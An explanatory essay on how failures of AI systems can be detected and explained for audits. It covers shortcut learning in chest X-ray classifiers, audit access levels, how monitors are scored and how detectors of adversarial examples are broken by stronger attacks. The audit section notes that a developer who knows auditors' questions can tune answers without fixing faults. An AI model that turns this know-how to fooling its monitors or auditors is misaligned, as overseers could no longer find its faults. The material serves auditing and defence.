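# How AI System Failures Can Be Detected and Explained: Criteria for Auditing Epistemic Transparency

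## What it means for a failure to be detectable and explicable

An AI system fails when it does not meet a stated requirement under stated conditions. For example, a translation program might drop a "not", or a medical classifier might score a sick patient as healthy. Anyone who checks the system, such as a hospital physicist, a regulator or an outside auditor, needs to be able to notice such failures and work out what causes them. Researchers discuss this ability under several names, including transparency, explainability and interpretability. "Epistemic transparency" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge") comes closest to it, but writers define the term differently.

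### A classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. One network, trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

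Much of the higher figure came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% at NIH, so knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict its label. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the pooled network within each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

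Neural networks can easily identify which hospital an image came from. The team trained another network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of its activity highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. The heat maps came only from this hospital-identifying network, so the researchers did not show that the pneumonia network used the token, although people often retell the study that way.

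DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested this more directly on COVID-19 classifiers. They built the classifiers the way several published systems had been built, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and other online sources and more than 100,000 negative images from NIH, so any difference between the sources was also a difference between positive and negative images. The classifiers lost about half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. The team then swapped laterality markers (labels showing which side of the body is which) between positive and negative images. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, which showed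 that the classifiers depended on the marker.

Whether such a classifier fails depends on what it is required to do. An AUC of 0.931 may be good enough if it has to rank patients well at NIH and Mount Sinai. If it has to judge the lungs, it fails on every image where the marker determined the score, even when its answer was right.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. A developer who tests only on held-out images from the training hospitals sees 0.931 and has no reason to worry. Comparing that result with the one from Indiana exposes the problem. Detectability is therefore how often and how soon people notice failures at a given rate of false alarms.

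The lower score in Indiana had several possible causes. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients. The hospitals' labels also came from different procedures, and only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Explicability is how well someone can identify the cause of a detected failure, and the evidence for it is a correct prediction of when the failure recurs, or a repair that works. Zech and colleagues tested a prediction using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between Mount Sinai and NIH. If the network exploits the difference in disease rates, the gap between its scores at the training hospitals and in Indiana should vanish when the rates are equal and widen when they diverge. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia rates of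 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. These results are good evidence that the disease rates mattered, but the marker swap is a better test of which image features the network used to identify the hospital.

### Transparent to whom

As a working definition, epistemic transparency is the degree to which a stated party, with stated access, can reliably detect and explain a system's failures. How transparent the X-ray classifier is therefore depends on who is examining it and what they have access to. An emergency doctor who sees one image and one score cannot tell that the score reflects a marker. A statistician in Indiana with a few thousand labelled local images can find that the AUC is lower than advertised, but will struggle to tell whether the cause is a shortcut or a difference in patients. Zech and colleagues had the training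 data and could run the experiment that distinguishes these causes.

Access alone was not enough to explain what the networks were doing. Another of them identified with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers had the images all along, but they understood how the network did this only after going through them by hand. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

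In *LLM-FACETS*, a framework for evaluating large language models (the text generators behind chatbots), Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) also argue that transparency depends on who needs the information. An engineer can easily read word-by-word probabilities, but they are no use to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model invents medical claims.

However, they use "epistemic transparency" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to communicate its uncertainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns each token tᵢ a probability p(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎) based on the tokens before it. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer of n tokens, (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎), gives a single measure of confidence, and low probabilities show where the model is more likely to have made something up. Under the working definition, this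 is one kind of evidence for detecting failures, useful to the extent that confidence is low when the answer is wrong, but it does little to explain them. It would not necessarily help with the X-ray classifier either, which can be confidently wrong because the marker is so easy to see.

In the philosophy of science, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, they could not know them all. Which elements matter depends on the process and on who is judging it. For example, one mathematician may need a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to state. Humphreys argued that large computations are a harder case because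 no human can examine and justify every element of them.

Humphreys's definition, too, is relative to a person, and the reference to time is useful for audits. The scanner difference was hidden from Zech's team until the day they looked. But his standard is much more demanding than the working definition. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters, and nobody knew what each of them contributed. It stayed opaque in his sense while the team found its failure and a good part of the cause. (Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, defends the further view that a strong record of accurate outputs can justify relying on an algorithm that remains opaque.)

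*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) divides the knowledge that Humphreys had treated as a whole into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others, and they expose different errors. Cosmologists found coding mistakes by comparing two standard software packages that should have agreed. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and people cannot discover these errors by reading the program.

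In the X-ray case, the code contains no error, and someone who read every line would find an ordinary training procedure. The fault lies in the rule that the network learned from unbalanced data, so the auditor lacks functional transparency about that rule rather than about the learning procedure. Run transparency also helps, because the auditor needs to know which scanner and which archive an image came from.

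Creel analyzes only opacity that troubles skilled people who build or use a system, and sets aside secrecy and lack of training. An auditor can rarely set these aside, because the developer may withhold the training data and the person who signs the report may not be able to read a heat map. The working definition covers these obstacles too, because it requires stating the party and the access that party has.

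### Stable under which changes

"Robustness" has suffered from a similar looseness. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, noted that machine-learning researchers either tie the word to one technical problem or leave it vague, and they proposed a common scheme. Someone who calls a system robust should name a target (the property that ought to stay stable), a modifier (the condition that changes), a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

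d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two states of the target and do(M = m) means setting the modifier to the value m by intervention.

For the X-ray classifier, let the target be the AUC and the modifier be the hospital that supplies the images, and suppose that an auditor tolerates a change of 0.05. The pooled network is not robust, because its AUC differs by 0.116 between its home hospitals and Indiana. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai images alone. Its AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.756 in Indiana (a change of 0.046) and 0.717 at NIH (a change of 0.085), so it passes if the domain contains only Indiana but fails if the domain also contains NIH. The pass is uncertain, because there are so few pneumonia cases that the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana AUC runs from 0.674 to 0.838.

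Freiesleben and Grote treat a system as either robust or not once someone has set how much change is tolerable, though an auditor can also report the size of the change and let others decide what is acceptable. They distinguish robustness from ordinary generalisation, which means a low error rate on new data from the same source as the training data. They focus mostly on distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. They also distinguish robustness from estimates of uncertainty, which weight each scenario by its likelihood. A system that exceeds the tolerance at one hospital within its domain is not robust, even if patients from that hospital are rare.

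The target of a robustness test can be the prediction for one patient rather than performance. The laterality marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues is such a test, with the marker as the modifier, and it identifies a cause. A test that changes the whole hospital alters the patients, scanners, labels and markers together, so it reveals much less about why the score changed.

Robustness and epistemic transparency can therefore come in any combination:

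| | Failures easy to detect and explain | Failures hard to detect and explain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stable across hospitals | A pneumonia classifier trained with equal disease rates at both hospitals, for researchers who can vary those rates | A classifier for collapsed lungs that looks for the chest tube used in treatment, where hospitals everywhere use such tubes |
| Performance drops at a new hospital | A COVID-19 classifier that depends on a marker, for an auditor who can swap the marker | The pooled pneumonia classifier, for a hospital that has no labelled images of its own |

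The top left-hand case is only partial. An AUC of about 0.74 leaves many errors, and the experiment with disease rates explains why the gap between hospitals closed but doesn't explain any individual error. Zech and colleagues raise the chest-tube classifier as a possibility because the tubes often appear in NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung. Such a classifier might pass tests at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in emergency department patients who don't yet have a tube.

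DeGrave and colleagues found that the differences in patient positioning their classifiers exploited also appeared in the outside data, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both places. A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, so a shortcut that works at both hospitals can be harder to find.

### Access, alarms and confidence

An audit assesses a system, and the evidence about it, against stated criteria. How much an auditor can find out depends partly on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity, and train it further. Grey-box access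 covers the levels in between, such as when the auditor also sees the probabilities behind an output. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, source code and the developer's internal test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The results therefore depend on which questions they choose, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. Auditors also cannot examine components separately, such as a filter that screens the outputs of a faulty model. With white-box access, they can search for failures far more efficiently, study the mechanism behind them, and train the model further to see whether it has dormant harmful abilities.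 With outside-the-box access, they can trace a problem to a dataset or to a decision by the developers.

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The X-ray studies partly support it. Testing the effect of swapping a marker requires only inputs and outputs, and source code would have revealed nothing. But someone first had to suspect the marker, and DeGrave's team did so by mapping what the trained networks responded to and comparing the datasets. Zech's team needed the training data to vary the disease rates. In these two studies, input/output access could confirm a cause that other kinds of access had helped to find.

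Developers also worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. They base their overall argument on which techniques each kind of access permits. Measuring how much more auditors catch with greater access requires experiments with known faults.

Detecting failures requires a monitor, which is a person or program that watches a system's outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected failures. Its detection rate is the share of failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags. Suppose a classifier misreads 200 of 10,000 X-rays, and a monitor flags 150 of those along with 490 of the 9,800 that the classifier read correctly. The detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, but fewer than a quarter of the 640 flagged cases are real failures,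 because failures are rare. Any monitor can catch more failures by flagging more cases, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate.

The same arithmetic applies to the search for a rare disease. Zech and colleagues set the pooled network's threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in Indiana. At that threshold, the network caught 38 of 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 images without pneumonia. These figures measure how well the network finds pneumonia, not how well a monitor finds the network's mistakes.

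A system's own confidence can serve as a monitor if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration at one site may not hold at another. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed pneumonia rates for their combinations of training and test hospitals. The slopes, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH to 10.4 for the reverse. Both networks had learned the disease rate at their training hospital and applied it at one where the rate was very different. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a program that gave every Mount Sinai patient a 34% chance of pneumonia would be well calibrated there but could not distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it.

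### Errors that people can still correct

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a central question for safety is whether the people and institutions around a model keep errors "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". The paper is a perspective that organises earlier research, with no new data or estimate of how common the problems are, but its four criteria apply easily to hospital practice. Errors stay visible if the hospital keeps comparing scores with later diagnoses. A radiologist can contest a score if she sees the evidence for it and has the time and authority to overrule it. The hospital can contain a fault by withdrawing the classifier from one department while it investigates, and can recover from the fault if its records show which patients to call back.

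Visibility is close to detectability, and explaining a score makes it easier to contest. The working definition does not cover containment or recovery. An auditor may fully understand a failure and still be unable to help the patients because the hospital can no longer identify them.

Kasneci and Kasneci worry most about systems that weaken the checks on themselves. After months of agreeing with a classifier, a radiologist may stop looking closely and rely on it more than the evidence supports. They call this gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". If they are right, a hospital's ability to notice failures can decline even when the classifier hasn't changed, so an auditor who measured that ability at installation would have to measure it again later.

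## Philosophical arguments on whether reliance requires transparency

A radiologist who has agreed with a classifier for months may have good grounds for relying on it even if she has no idea how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough or whether someone must also examine how the system works. If a good record is enough, an auditor may need only test results and maintenance logs. Otherwise the auditor needs access to the model's internals, or at least tests that show why its answers are right.

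### What inspection might add to testing

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, summarised a common view in its blog post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, black-box testing gives some confidence that a system will behave as intended, but people can check a system in more ways if they can also inspect its internal workings. For example, engineers can look for contradictions in a program that consists of explicit logical statements. Sometimes they can prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, which can expose bugs that testing would be unlikely to trigger. Engineers have used such proofs on flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers.

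The most flexible methods tend to be the hardest to inspect. MIRI cites a graph by Schultz and Cronin (2003) that compares a few methods, including neural networks. The more "robust" methods on the graph are generally less transparent. "Robust" here means useful on a wide variety of problems and data, so the graph is not evidence that opaque systems perform more stably when conditions change.

MIRI also suggested that a program with 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, the network might be easier, because a person can at least query it for the probability of a statement. The type of method may be a poor guide to transparency, since engineers can express the same probabilistic model in either form. Some of what people call transparency may come from the user interface. MIRI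 mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear display.

Proofs have limits too, because they cover only the conditions that engineers thought to specify. Nobody has formally specified what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so nobody can prove that a classifier identifies it correctly. The case for inspecting systems that learn from data therefore depends mostly on whether inspection gives useful clues about what they learned.

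### Justification from outside the program

*Computational reliabilism* is the view that people can be justified in believing a program's output without seeing how the program produced it. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2018), compare a computer simulation to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine doesn't.

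*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. On the transparency account, a person's belief is justified if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output and the person has reasons to believe that this is what happened. On Durán's account, the belief is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. Such a system produces true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with "reliability indicators", which are signs of competent work.

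*Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, a set of lecture slides by Durán, makes two objections to the transparency account. The first is that if people use an opaque program to explain an opaque algorithm, they need another program to explain the explainer, and so on. They can stop this regress by using an explainer simple enough to read, or by making the algorithm itself readable. The second objection is that the evidence for the output then comes from the same algorithm that produced it, which Durán considers circular. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the heat map for the label "husky" is no better evidence for that label than the heat map for "transverse flute" is for its label.

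These objections count against believing an output just because someone can trace its computation, but they count less against inspecting a model to find faults. If a heat map highlights a marker on an X-ray, an auditor can check the map by swapping the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, rather than taking the map on trust.

Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* describes the indicators in detail. It presents them as grounds for trust, so the last column below is an inference from what each indicator involves.

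| Indicator | What people check | Could it reveal a new kind of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the code meets its specification and the outputs match independent data | Yes, if the tests include the conditions that trigger the failure |
| Track record | Whether this program or its components have worked before | Only after the failure has happened and someone has noticed it |
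| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists chose suitable data, concepts and settings | Yes, if a specialist recognises an assumption that doesn't hold |
| Fit with scientific knowledge | Whether the program or its outputs agree with accepted theories | Yes, if the wrong output looks implausible |
| Scientific debate | Whether other researchers accept the evidence and the remaining errors | Yes, but often only after publication |

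A good track record can hide a fault that causes failure only under new conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because its navigation software, which had worked on Ariane 4, tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit integer that was too small to hold it. Durán argues that formal verification would have caught the error. This is plausible only if the engineers had verified the software against Ariane 5's flight path.

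Expert knowledge and scientific theory can expose problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals", and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but AUC measures how often the network scores a randomly chosen "criminal" above a randomly chosen "non-criminal".) When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still rejects the classifier, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and no accepted theory connects it to facial features.

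He reaches this verdict without looking inside the network, which counts in favour of computational reliabilism. However, the verdict doesn't show what the network had learned, and neither does the random-label test. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with everything in the photographs, including any difference in how the two groups were photographed, so a network that relied on such a difference would also have dropped to chance accuracy.

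Local experts can find failures by comparing a program's outputs with their own judgements. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite its success in the US market, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or nearly matched those of local clinicians. He also discusses a model by Caruana and colleagues that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were accurate, but they reflected the care these patients had actually received, whereas doctors expect a risk score to show the risk if everyone received the same care. Anyone could find this pattern by comparing scores for patients with and without asthma, but only if they thought to check asthma or used a model that displays such patterns.

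Humphreys challenged reliabilism by pointing to errors too rare to affect the success rate but serious enough to destroy trust, such as a forensic program placing an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. This gives investigators a list of things to check after a failure, but nobody may know beforehand that an indicator is missing.

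Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a track record and expert approval are good evidence only where people already have sound standards for using a model, but that machine learning often disrupts those standards. Scholars disagree, for example, about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores. In their view, computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of a model's reliability that it is supposed to provide.

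Supporters can reply that the indicators were never meant to be conclusive. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which means that people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. It treats a system's reliability as a *defeasible* reason to use its outputs, one that new evidence can overturn. An auditor's job is largely to look for such evidence, but an auditor can't tell from a list of reasons for trust where to find it.

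### Errors that no expert would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that how well a judgement is justified depends on the type of errors its source makes as well as their rate. In their example, an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a program judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the program in 990. On error rates alone, the program's judgement is better justified.

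People know roughly what kinds of mistakes other people make, so they can often judge a human expert without considering them. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who almost always identifies photographs of cubes correctly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. One such answer would make us doubt that he knew what a cube was, although it would barely change his success rate.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error *strange* if it results from a change in the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the output radically wrong. Such errors don't require an attacker. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of ordinary photographs that cause image classifiers to make them. In medicine, strange errors are most likely when a program chooses among many diagnoses, because a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a radical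 mistake.

Strange errors are hard to anticipate because a model may treat things as similar that people consider very different. A person's second guess for a picture of an elephant might be a hippopotamus, but a model's could be almost anything. People also can't easily recognise the inputs that cause these errors. A good average score therefore shows roughly how often a system fails in familiar conditions, but gives little indication of what the next failure will be.

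The program makes 10 errors for every 50 the oncologist makes, but it does more harm overall if its errors are on average more than five times as harmful. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that nobody can accurately quantify how well a model's record justifies its outputs. This conclusion seems too strong for errors that have already occurred, since an auditor can weight those by severity, but it is more convincing for kinds of error that nobody has seen.

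Humphreys suggested directly limiting how strange a model's errors can be. For every input x, a model g's output g(x) should be within a threshold δ of an accurate answer, with distance based on experts' judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite set of tests can establish that a model meets this rule. The rule might also exclude an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors, and leave hospitals with one that makes more errors of the familiar kind.

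The argument weakens the case for relying on averages but does not show that inspection would help. Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope for a general theory of which input patterns cause strange errors. Until one exists, an auditor can at least report what a system's errors are like as well as how many it makes.

### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a sensible reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that beliefs based on a reliable algorithm can fall short of knowledge in the same way. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 98% of the time, but its answers don't depend on any patient's condition.

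Vandenburgh uses the *safety condition* on knowledge, which says that a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Let w be the actual situation and let d(w, w′) measure how much another possible situation w′ differs from it. An output is safe if it is correct in every situation w′ in which the algorithm gives the same output and

d(w, w′) < ε.

Safety explains why shortcuts are a problem even when the answer is right. Suppose a classifier correctly reports that a patient has COVID-19. If it would still report COVID-19 in a nearby situation where the patient had healthy lungs but the same posture and the same marker on the image, its original answer was correct but unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by combining healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 images, and their classifiers performed worse.

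The condition also connects knowledge to robustness. A classifier might distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs but mistake SARS for COVID-19. Its correct report of COVID-19 can be safe in a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS. The same report about the same patient would be unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. An auditor therefore can't judge safety without knowing where people will use the system.

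However, a safe system doesn't have to withstand every possible change. Vandenburgh argues that vulnerability to deliberate manipulation matters only where an attack is likely, and that a hospital can also protect itself by securing its images. He gives a similar answer to the problem of strange error. People make strange errors too, such as mistaking painted barn fronts for barns when they drive through an area full of them, and the importance of these errors depends on how likely people are to encounter such conditions.

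Safety also gives a reason to be careful with inspection. Vandenburgh describes a program that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The program is always right, but an accurate explanation of its answer for x = 1 and y = 1 would mention y, which should be irrelevant. An auditor who rejected the program for this reason would be raising a false alarm.

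The main difficulty is deciding which situations are nearby. Moving a patient a few centimetres hardly changes the situation but can alter most of the pixels in the image. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical but the situations are very different. Vandenburgh leaves a formal measure of nearness to future work, so two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an output was safe.

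A reliabilist might also object that knowledge is too high a standard. Doctors often act on laboratory tests with known error rates, and they order a second test when a mistake could cause serious harm. But reliabilists can accept part of Vandenburgh's argument. As Grote and colleagues explain, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman requires reliability across a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones. This range also depends on a measure of similarity, and an auditor would test for this local reliability in much the same way as for safety.

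### When explanations agree

Auditors often use explanation methods to decide which features to test. *Saliency maps* are heat maps of the parts of an image that influence the output. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one input, and SHAP divides an output among the input's features. These methods can give different explanations of the same output, and usually nobody knows the correct explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria that an explanation should meet before people trust it.

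Let z be an input together with the model's output. E(z) is the explanation from one method, and Ê(z) is the explanation from another. The function φ converts Ê(z) into the same format as E(z), d measures the distance between explanations, and d′ measures the distance between cases. The other Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context.

*Explanatory robustness* (ER) means that different methods with the same goal agree for the right reasons:

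- **ER-1:** d(E(zᵢ), φ(Ê(zᵢ))) < ε
- **ER-2:** if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > γ, then d(E(zᵢ), φ(Ê(zⱼ))) > η

ER-1 requires two methods to explain the same case in nearly the same way. ER-2 requires one method's explanation of a case to differ from the other method's explanation of a very different case. Without ER-2, the two methods could pass by highlighting the centre of every image.

*Explanation-method robustness* (EMR) concerns a single method:

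- **EMR-1:** if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < α, then d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) < δ
- **EMR-2:** if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > β, then d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) > κ

The method must therefore explain similar cases similarly and very different cases differently. Sometimes very different cases do deserve the same explanation, such as two dissimilar X-rays that show pneumonia in the same part of the lung. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version of EMR-2, which only requires such matches to be rare:

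Pr[d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > β] < λ.

ER-2 has a similar weaker version, and both criteria have versions that compare whole models. An auditor would first check each method for EMR, then check whether the methods agree.

Popular methods have failed these conditions in other researchers' experiments. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most saliency maps looked very similar for trained networks and networks with random weights, which violates the whole-model version of EMR-2. In another study, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map even though the predictions stayed the same, which violates EMR-1. In some comparisons, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed, so they failed ER-1 in those cases.

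A made-up example shows how methods can agree and all be wrong. Suppose that an X-ray classifier calculates

score = 0.8 × max(m, b) + 0.2 × s,

where m, b and s are 1 if the image contains a hospital's marker, the hospital's typical border and a shadow on the lung, and 0 otherwise. Three explanation methods hide one feature at a time and record how far the score falls. One covers the feature in black, another blurs it and another fills it with average pixels. Suppose that all three hide it completely.

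| Image | Score | Fall without marker | Fall without border | Fall without shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: marker, border and shadow | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B: marker and border | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: shadow only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

For image A, all three methods indicate that only the lung shadow matters, so they satisfy ER-1. But the marker and the border are substitutes, so hiding either one alone leaves the score at 1.0, while hiding both reduces it to 0.2. None of the three methods shows that most of the score comes from signs of the hospital.

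Images A and C and their scores are very different, but their explanations are identical, so each method fails EMR-2. But an auditor whose images all came from the hospital with the marker and border would see only A and B. The explanations for A and B differ by 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.1 for explanations, the methods would meet all four conditions and still be wrong. The auditor could discover the error by adding a method with different weaknesses, such as SHAP, which is based on averages over many combinations of features. An exact calculation for image A would assign 0.4 to the marker, 0.4 to the border and 0.2 to the shadow.

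Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can be incorrect, and present their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They describe their study as "purely conceptual". It contains no new experiments, and they leave whoever applies the criteria to set the tolerances. The studies they cite show that violations make explanations less trustworthy. Researchers would need test cases with a known correct explanation, such as models with planted faults, to find out how often explanations that meet both criteria are correct.

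## Mathematical results on robustness, detection and the limits of testing

Rathkopf and Heinrichs pointed out that no finite set of tests can rule out strange errors. Other researchers have tried to prove or quantify such limits. Their results bear on practical questions, such as whether a detector can make up for a fragile classifier and how much an auditor learns from a test that finds no failures. All of these results depend on assumptions, some of which rarely hold in a real audit.

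### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system give a wrong output. Classifiers that withstand such alterations are difficult to build, so many researchers have tried to build detectors instead, which are classifiers that can also reject an input. This seems easier, because a detector only has to reject an altered input, whereas a classifier that cannot reject inputs has to label it correctly.

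*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that robust detection and robust classification are almost equivalent tasks if computing time doesn't matter. The distance between two images can be, for example, the size of the difference between their pixels. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2 if it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

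Anyone who has a detector that is robust at ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image x̂, which may be an altered version of some original x. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

If the attacker moved x by no more than ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but its label will still be right. By the triangle inequality,

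d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ is within ε of the original, where every image that the detector accepts gets the correct label. The same argument covers step 1, since x̂ is also within ε of x. The new classifier's error rate under attack is therefore no higher than the detector's. Error-correcting codes follow the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

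This classifier is unusable in practice. Even a tiny colour photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so there are too many nearby images to check, and no efficient method reliably finds one that a neural network will accept. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data. Evidence in 2022 suggested that a lack of data limited the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power did. If so, even a very slow classifier would be a breakthrough if it were much more robust. The premise about data is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

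He then worked out what the published results for 14 detectors implied. For 12 of them, the corresponding classifier would have been more robust than the best known one. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The corresponding classifier would be 75% accurate at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Some margins were much smaller, such as 7% against 5% for a detector tested on ImageNet. Another team reported good results on handwritten digits with a distance limit so large that an attacker could often turn one digit into another.

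Most of the teams had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One method provably classifies 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a certain distance, and another provably classifies or rejects 37% correctly at twice that distance.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. However, this detector may also reject many unaltered images.

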